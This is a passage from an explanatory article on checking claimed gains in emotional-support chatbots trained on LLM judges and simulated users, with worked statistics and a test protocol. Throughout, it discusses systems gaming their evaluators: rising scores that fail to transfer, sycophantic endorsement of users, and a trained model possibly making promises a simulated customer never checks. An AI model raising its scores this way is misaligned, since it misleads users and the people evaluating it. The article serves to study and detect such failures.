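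Fresh ratings also help only with errors that raters notice. People would quickly mark down a reply that rambles or ignores the conversation. But the lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues often missed endorsement, so an evaluator retrained on ratings like theirs could reward it in every round.

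## Independent checks on a claimed gain

An evaluator retrained on fresh ratings still belongs to the team trying to raise its scores. To check whether a gain is real, others need evidence that was not used to produce it. The options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a second judge, a different simulated user, users who are hard to help, tests for side effects, and a blinded comparison in which people judge the optimised system's own replies.

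### A sixfold rise on one simulator

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because its gain is very large and other teams have since run their own tests on it. It used the simulated user from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model held conversations of up to ten turns with this user, and the reward for each conversation was the final emotion score divided by its maximum of 100. The best version of the model also wrote out its thoughts before each reply.

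| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations that succeeded | 2% | 42% |
| Conversations that failed | 76% | 9% |
| Average score in everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |

GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 79.9 on the same emotional-support test.

Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable", meaning that the simulated user derives each change in its score from written reasoning about its personality, its goals and the conversation. In mathematics, the word means that a program can check an answer. The written reasoning makes the score easier to inspect than the output of an ordinary reward model. But a language model writes that reasoning, so it can show why the score rose without showing that a person would have felt better.

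DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in training and, by default, in the test. It also labelled the strategies in the trained model's replies when the researchers analysed what had changed. The 65.9-point gain is therefore excellent evidence that the training worked on this simulator, but much weaker evidence that it would work with other simulators or real people.

### How much a second judge can confirm

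The easiest check is to score the system with a held-out evaluator, one not used to train or select it. This can expose tricks that work only on the original evaluator. If replies have grown to the maximum length because one reward model scores longer replies higher, an evaluator without that bias should show little or no gain.

A second judge is fully independent only if its errors are unrelated to the first judge's. Take replies whose quality Q varies from one to the next, and let two judges score them as

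first score = Q + E₁

second score = Q + E₂

Suppose that Q, E₁ and E₂ all have a variance of 1, that neither error depends on quality, and that the two errors correlate at 0.5. A system then selects replies by the first score, which rises by 1 point. With bell-shaped distributions, the average change in anything else equals its covariance with the first score, divided by the variance of the first score, which is 2:

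- Quality has a covariance of 1 with the first score, so it rises by 1/2, or 0.50.
- The second judge's error has a covariance of 0.5 with the first score, so it rises by 0.5/2, or 0.25.
- The second score rises by the sum, 0.75.

The second judge confirms 75% of the gain, of which only 50% is real. More generally, it confirms (1 + ρ)/2 of the gain, where ρ is the correlation between the errors:

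| Correlation between errors | Gain the second judge confirms | Gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help. If ten held-out judges all had errors that correlated at 0.5 with the first judge's, their average score would also rise by 0.75.

LLM judges seem to share errors. The judges in *HEART* matched people on 78.7% of choices. If their disagreements with people had been independent, two judges would have agreed with each other on about 66% of choices (0.787² + 0.213²), but they agreed on 85.9%. Some of the excess comes from noise in the human choices, because two good judges will both disagree with a careless rater. But that noise can't explain the judges' shared preference for generic warm messages.

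A team can estimate ρ, the correlation between the two judges' errors, by collecting human ratings for a sample of replies, subtracting them from both judges' scores and correlating the differences. It should average several ratings per reply, because noise in a single rating is subtracted from both scores and makes the judges' errors look more correlated than they are.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used a held-out judge in a small experiment in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on empathy scores from GLM-4-9B and tested it with GPT-4o. On CounselBench, a set of mental health questions, Qwen's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 on a 5-point scale. The gain is probably not just a quirk of GLM-4-9B, because the two judges come from different companies and the test questions differed from the training prompts.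 By the calculation above, though, anything from half to nearly all of the gain could be real, even if both judges had been equally accurate to begin with.

A failed check is more informative than a passed one. If a competent second judge finds no gain, the higher score needs an explanation other than better dialogue. Before concluding this, the team should confirm that the second judge can detect improvements, since a judge that gives nearly every reply the same score will miss real gains.

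### Changing the simulated user

Switching to a different simulated user tests more than adding a second judge, because it changes the conversation as well as the score. A system that has learned which sentences draw favorable reactions from one simulator will get different replies from another and have to respond to them.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of simulator matters. The benchmark covers four situations: comforting someone in distress (Support), holding a boundary under pressure (Defense), regaining trust after a mistake (Repair) and getting to know someone (Charm). The simulated user tracks its negative emotion and its relationship with the chatbot. The chatbot scores 0 if the user ends where it started, 100 if the user reaches a realistic target for that scenario, and −100 if the conversation breaks down.

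Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models with Qwen3-Max as the user, then again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each simulator gave a higher score to its own model:

| Model tested | Qwen3-Max as user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Human rating (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 (3rd) | 14.8 (11th) | 1487 (8th) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 (10th) | 23.3 (2nd) | 1484 (9th) |

Qwen3-Max was 6.2 points ahead with one simulator and 8.5 points behind with the other. People considered the two models practically equal. The bias seems fairly specific to the simulator's own model, since the related Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored slightly lower with Qwen3-Max simulating the user than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

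The human ratings came from 42 annotators who played the users themselves. Each annotator followed a scenario's profile, talked to two anonymous models side by side and chose the one that handled the scenario better. The human ranking from 4,416 comparisons correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from the Qwen3-Max simulator and at 0.70 with the ranking from the DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulator, with each simulator's own model excluded.

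Those correlations depend heavily on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which came last on all three lists. Without them, the published ranks give correlations of about 0.71 and 0.52. Simulators are evidently better at identifying weak models than at ranking strong ones. People ranked Gemini 3 Flash second, for example, while the simulators ranked it eighth and tenth. Sampled dialogues suggested that people gave more weight than the simulators did to phrasing that put the chatbot on the user's side, such as offering to work out a problem together.

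Zhu and colleagues then trained two models with Qwen3-Max as the user and tested them with both simulators.

| Model | Gain with training simulator | Gain with other simulator | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 40.3 | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3 | 13.1 | 52% |

With a different simulator from the one used in training, the smaller model kept almost all of its gain, while the larger model lost about half. The larger model scored above all 15 models on the leaderboard with the training simulator, but would have come eighth with the other. One possible reason is that the smaller model started with obvious faults that any user would want corrected, while more of what the larger model had left to learn was specific to Qwen3-Max's preferences.

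The larger model looks better on EQ-Bench 3, which uses a different rubric to test broader social reasoning, with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. Its score rose from 74.3 to 84.5, while the smaller model's rose from 73.5 to 80.1. The larger model's improvement is therefore not limited to Qwen3-Max's preferences, although a third language model with a third rubric may still share some of them.

The small model's scores fell most between simulators in Support (9.1 points) and Charm (8.2 points). Zhu and colleagues suggest that these two depend more on subjective impressions of warmth, whereas Repair and Defense involve concrete behavior such as admitting a mistake. This is a problem for evaluating supportive dialogue, because the usual scores mostly measure warmth.

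### RLVER with other simulated users

RLVER has had a harder test of this kind. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a simulator, MindFlow, that tracks how a person feels separately from how well they understand and plan for their problem. They used it to train their own model, NeMo, which they compared with RLVER.

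Points on different benchmarks aren't comparable, but all of these tests include the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4o, so we can measure how much of the gap between those two models RLVER closes on each.

| Test | Untrained | RLVER | GPT-4o | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER's main test | 13.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 99% |
| RLVER's everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 | 80.9 | 56% |
| MindFlow | 58.9 | 66.9 | 80.6 | 37% |
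| MindFlow with shifted user needs | 51.6 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 65% |

RLVER improves on the untrained model in every row, so its training clearly taught it something that carries over. It draws level with GPT-4o only on the test that matches its training. (The GPT-4o versions may differ between the two papers, and everyday chat isn't what RLVER was trained for.)

MindFlow can also use different language models to simulate the user. RLVER's advantage over the untrained model was 8.0 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, but only 2.1 with GPT-4o mini. Its advantage on the emotional part of the score, which is closest to what RLVER optimises, fell from 12.8 points to 3.0. RLVER's original simulator was also a DeepSeek model, so shared preferences may explain the difference, but two simulators are too few to be confident.

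Bo and colleagues ran similar checks on NeMo. On MindFlow, it scored 20.2 points above the untrained model. They also tested it with simulators from two earlier projects, PPDPP and ES-VR, which score progress in understanding the problem. NeMo's advantage on that measure was 12.6 points on MindFlow, 7.3 on PPDPP and 10.3 on ES-VR. The scales may not match, but the gain persisted on both of the earlier simulators.

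The gain from the second stage of NeMo's training transferred less well than the gain from the first. In the first stage, the model imitated replies that DeepSeek-V3.2 had rewritten with access to the simulated user's hidden needs. In the second, it learned directly from MindFlow's scores by reinforcement learning, which added 5.6 points on the original users but only 1.7 when Bo and colleagues shifted the pattern of users' needs.

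### Users who are hard to help

Most simulated users are honest and willing to be comforted. A system can score well with them by being warm, but it may still give in when someone insists on being told they are right.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER on users who manipulate the chatbot, escalate the conflict or press for unconditional validation. The benchmark has six types of adversarial conversation and penalises formulaic replies. RLVER scored 0.963 and the untrained model of the same size scored 0.761, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. RLVER also detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often, and none of its conversations collapsed.

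The experiment's 480 dialogues covered eight conditions, with two RLVER models and two untrained models each tested with and without written thoughts. If the dialogues were evenly divided, the main comparison rests on about 120 of them. That is still enough to establish a difference this large on this benchmark.

In the retest, S K and colleagues also measured how well a model keeps track of the user's emotional state, separately from how well it improves that state. RLVER got better at making simulated users feel better but showed no detectable gain in tracking how they felt (p = 0.650). This would make sense if training had mainly taught it a style of reply that this kind of user likes. However, a modest improvement in tracking could have gone undetected.

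S K and colleagues limit their conclusions to "this simulator family", which matters because a more hostile user built on the same principles may reward the same phrases. A person who demands validation may also feel better when they get it, so a high final score could mean that the chatbot gave in. Oddly, the untrained model scored 13.3 out of 100 with the original users but 0.761 with the adversarial ones. If the maximum is 1, as it is for RLVER's reward, the adversarial users were apparently much easier to please.

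*EIBench* has a more demanding version of this check. In its Defense scenarios, the user wants something the chatbot shouldn't grant, such as a refund long after the deadline. All 15 leaderboard models left the simulated user worse off than at the start. Training raised Qwen3-8B from −21.4 to 0.2, so the average user ended about where they began.

In one example, the untrained model repeats a 14-day refund policy almost word for word, and the customer gets angrier. The trained model asks what went wrong with the product, then offers to log a request for a fix and credit the customer for the wasted time. Zhu and colleagues consider this a solution within the policy. The conversation is much better if the customer would actually receive the credit. But a simulated customer never checks whether the credit arrives, so a system could raise its score by making promises that won't be kept.

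Training a chatbot with difficult simulated users does not necessarily improve its scores when it is tested with them. Wang and colleagues built a more reserved simulated user that accepted 33% of the chatbot's strategies, compared with 52% for the original user. A model trained with the reserved user scored 44.7 on the harder test, while one trained with the original user scored 59.6. The reserved user may have given the small model too little positive feedback to learn from.

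### Looking for damage elsewhere

A system can improve on one quality while getting worse on others. With supportive systems, it is especially important to check whether replies agree too readily, mislead the user or encourage too much reliance on the system, because such replies can often make someone feel better.

Besides measuring empathy, Shi and colleagues ran their empathy-trained model on ten other tests:

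| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Avoids siding with the user's stated opinion | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Honest under pressure | 26% | 20% |
| Recalls facts correctly | 35% | 29% |
| Responds safely to harmful requests | 92% | 92% |

The second row reports a test of sycophancy. The model reads a profile of someone with a stated opinion on philosophy, language research or politics, then answers a question on the same subject. Empathy training raised the model's empathy, but the model still chose the answer that matched the person's opinion 96.9% of the time, compared with 96.4% before training.

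The change, four or five of 900 questions, does not rule out that the training encourages sycophancy, because a model that already agrees 96% of the time has almost no room to get worse. A useful test for side effects must include cases where the original model could do noticeably worse. For a supportive chatbot, these would involve people whose account of a conflict is doubtful and whom the original system sometimes questions.

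The other losses are also uncertain. The honesty test has 125 questions, so a fall of six percentage points is seven or eight answers and could easily be due to chance. The fall in factual recall is more convincing because it was measured on 500 questions, though the test requires an exact match and may mark a reworded correct answer wrong. Shi and colleagues ran this experiment once, on one model, and call it preliminary.

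Their main study shows why a side-effect test needs a control. They trained three models on the same conversations in different tones. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the original replies cut its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 39% to 25%, while training it on the warm version left it at 41%. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 59% with warm replies and to 55% with neutral ones. If they had tested only DeepSeek-R1 with warm replies, they might have blamed warmth for the drop. The losses came largely from training on conversations unlike the test questions, so a team that finds a harmful side effect should compare its system with one trained on similar text for some other purpose.

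A general safety score covers only part of this. In Bo and colleagues' study, an independent judge gave NeMo's replies 4.43 out of 5 for overall safety, compared with 3.89 for the untrained model. None of the replies scored below 3, which is reassuring about gross failures. But the categories cover risk awareness, exploration, support, validation and boundaries, and a reply that confirms a false grievance could do well on most of them.

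RLVER's use of praise and "deep empathy" rose sharply during training, which may be a warning sign. The "deep empathy" category includes understanding a person's hidden intention. It also includes agreeing with the person's view through self-disclosure and telling the supporter's own story, though a chatbot has no such story. Separate figures for these behaviors would show whether RLVER had become more perceptive or more agreeable.

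### People judging the optimised system

In a blinded human comparison, people see the old and new systems' replies in random order and choose between them without knowing which is which. This is the only one of these checks that can rule out a preference shared by language models in general as the explanation for the gain.

The replies that people judge must come from the optimised system, because optimisation tends to favour replies that the evaluator rates higher than people do. The human comparisons in *EIBench* support its ranking of 15 existing models, but they did not include the two models that Zhu and colleagues trained, so nobody in that experiment was asked whether the 44.8-point gain felt like an improvement.

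The comparison must also include the untrained model. For NeMo, four college students read pairs of conversations with the same simulated person, one from NeMo and one from RLVER, another trained system. They judged how natural, attentive and emotionally connected each chatbot was. They preferred NeMo on most dimensions, and still preferred it overall when the conversations came from other simulators or the replies came from a test on real counselling dialogues. This is good evidence that NeMo is better than RLVER, but it doesn't measure NeMo's gain over the untrained model. It also wouldn't show whether people disliked both trained systems.

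Taking part in a conversation also makes it easier to notice an unproductive question than reading the transcript does. The annotators in *EIBench* did take part, but they were acting out someone else's trouble. People with a real, mild problem of their own would be better judges of whether the chatbot's replies feel comforting. None of these comparisons can measure effects months later, which requires an outcome trial.

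### Correcting many machine scores with a few human ratings

A random sample of human ratings can correct the average of a much larger set of machine scores. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. It estimates the change in evaluator error on the sample and removes it from the gain on the full set:

corrected gain = judge's gain on the large set + (people's gain − judge's gain on the sample)

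Suppose a team has replies from an old and a new system to each of 2,200 messages, and an LLM judge scores every reply on a 5-point scale. The team picks 200 of the messages at random, and people rate both replies to each without knowing which system wrote which.

| Who rated | Messages | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The 2,000 without human ratings | 0.40 |
| Judge | The 200 in the sample | 0.42 |
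| People | The same 200 | 0.18 |

On the sample, the judge's scores overstate the gain by 0.24. Subtracting that from the published gain of 0.40 leaves 0.16, so 60% of the published gain came from a change in the judge's error.

The correction has its own uncertainty. Say that people's gains vary from message to message with a standard deviation of 1.0, the judge's with 0.8, and that the two correlate at 0.7. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.8), or 0.72. The standard error of the corrected gain is

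√(0.8²/2000 + 0.72²/200) = 0.054

and the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.27. The 200 human ratings alone would give 0.18, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.32. To get the narrower interval without the judge, people would have to rate about 340 messages.

The saving depends on how well the judge's gains track people's gains on the same message. At a correlation of 0.3, the difference would vary more than the human ratings themselves, and the correction would make the estimate worse. A refined version avoids this by giving the machine scores less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of machine scores, 200 human-rated messages are worth this many:

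| Correlation between judge's and people's gains | Equivalent number of human-rated messages |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

Landesberg found that judges are often much less accurate when comparing replies to the same prompt than they are overall, so many teams will be nearer the top of this table than the bottom.

The method can use an inaccurate judge, even one whose errors don't average zero, but the sample must be random. If the team hand-picks the 200 messages, as CCN's developers picked their 24, the judge's error on them may not match its error elsewhere. The team must also keep the judge fixed and not adjust its prompt to fit the sampled ratings. The standard error above assumes independent messages and a reasonably large sample, so a team with only two raters needs a calculation that allows for their personal tastes.

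Even when all of these conditions hold, the method has two limits. It corrects an average, so it can't identify which individual replies the judge overrated, and a system that selects replies by score will keep choosing them. It also can't correct for anything the raters overlook.

### A protocol for RLVER's gain

We can use RLVER's published results to make a prediction that human raters could test. Of its conversations, 42% succeeded, 9% failed and 49% fell in between, compared with 2%, 76% and 22% for the untrained model. If we draw one conversation from each at random, RLVER's has the better result 78% of the time, ties 18% of the time and has the worse result 3% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly gives RLVER a win rate of 88%. If the simulated user's reactions match those of real people, people should prefer RLVER about that often.

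A team could test this in six steps:

1. **Register the claim.** Before collecting any data, publish the target, the comparison and the analysis. Here the claim is that people with an everyday problem feel better supported by RLVER than by the untrained model. The team might set 60% as the smallest preference worth having.
2. **Freeze the systems.** Both models get the same instructions and both write out their thoughts, which users don't see. Otherwise some of the gain could come from the prompt. A third model, trained on similar conversations without the emotion reward, serves as a control for side effects.
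3. **Change the simulator and the rubric.** Simulated users from at least two companies other than DeepSeek talk to all three models about new problems. A held-out judge scores the same conversations under a different rubric.
4. **Look for damage.** The models answer a separate set of 200 messages in which the person's account is doubtful or they demand agreement. Trained raters mark whether each reply states a guess about somebody's motives as fact.
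5. **Ask people.** Three hundred participants each discuss a mild problem of their own with both models, in random order, and choose the one that supported them better. By the formula used for CCN's pilot, that is enough to detect a preference of about 58%. The team also reports reply lengths and the preference adjusted for them.
6. **Correct the machine scores.** Trained raters score a random 200 pairs of the simulated conversations, and the team uses them to correct the held-out judge's average gain.

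The team should also say in advance which results would count against the claim.

| Check | Supports a real gain | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Other simulators and rubric | RLVER leads the untrained model on all of them | The lead disappears outside the DeepSeek family |
| Doubtful accounts | No more endorsement than the control | Clearly more endorsement than the control |
| Participants' choices | The interval lies above 50% | The interval includes 50%, or lies below it |
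| Corrected judge scores | The interval lies above zero | The interval includes zero, or lies below it |

An interval that includes 50% would leave the claim unproved rather than refuted. If the whole interval lay below 60%, the team could say that any improvement was smaller than the minimum it had decided was worthwhile.

Suppose 186 of the 300 participants choose RLVER, which is 62%, with an interval from 56% to 67%. People do feel better supported, but the simulator badly overstated the difference, because its 88% is far outside the interval. If the trained raters also find endorsement in 35% of RLVER's replies to doubtful accounts and 20% of the control's, the team has made people feel more comforted but made the dialogue worse by the raters' standard. It should then report both results and withdraw any general claim that the support is better.
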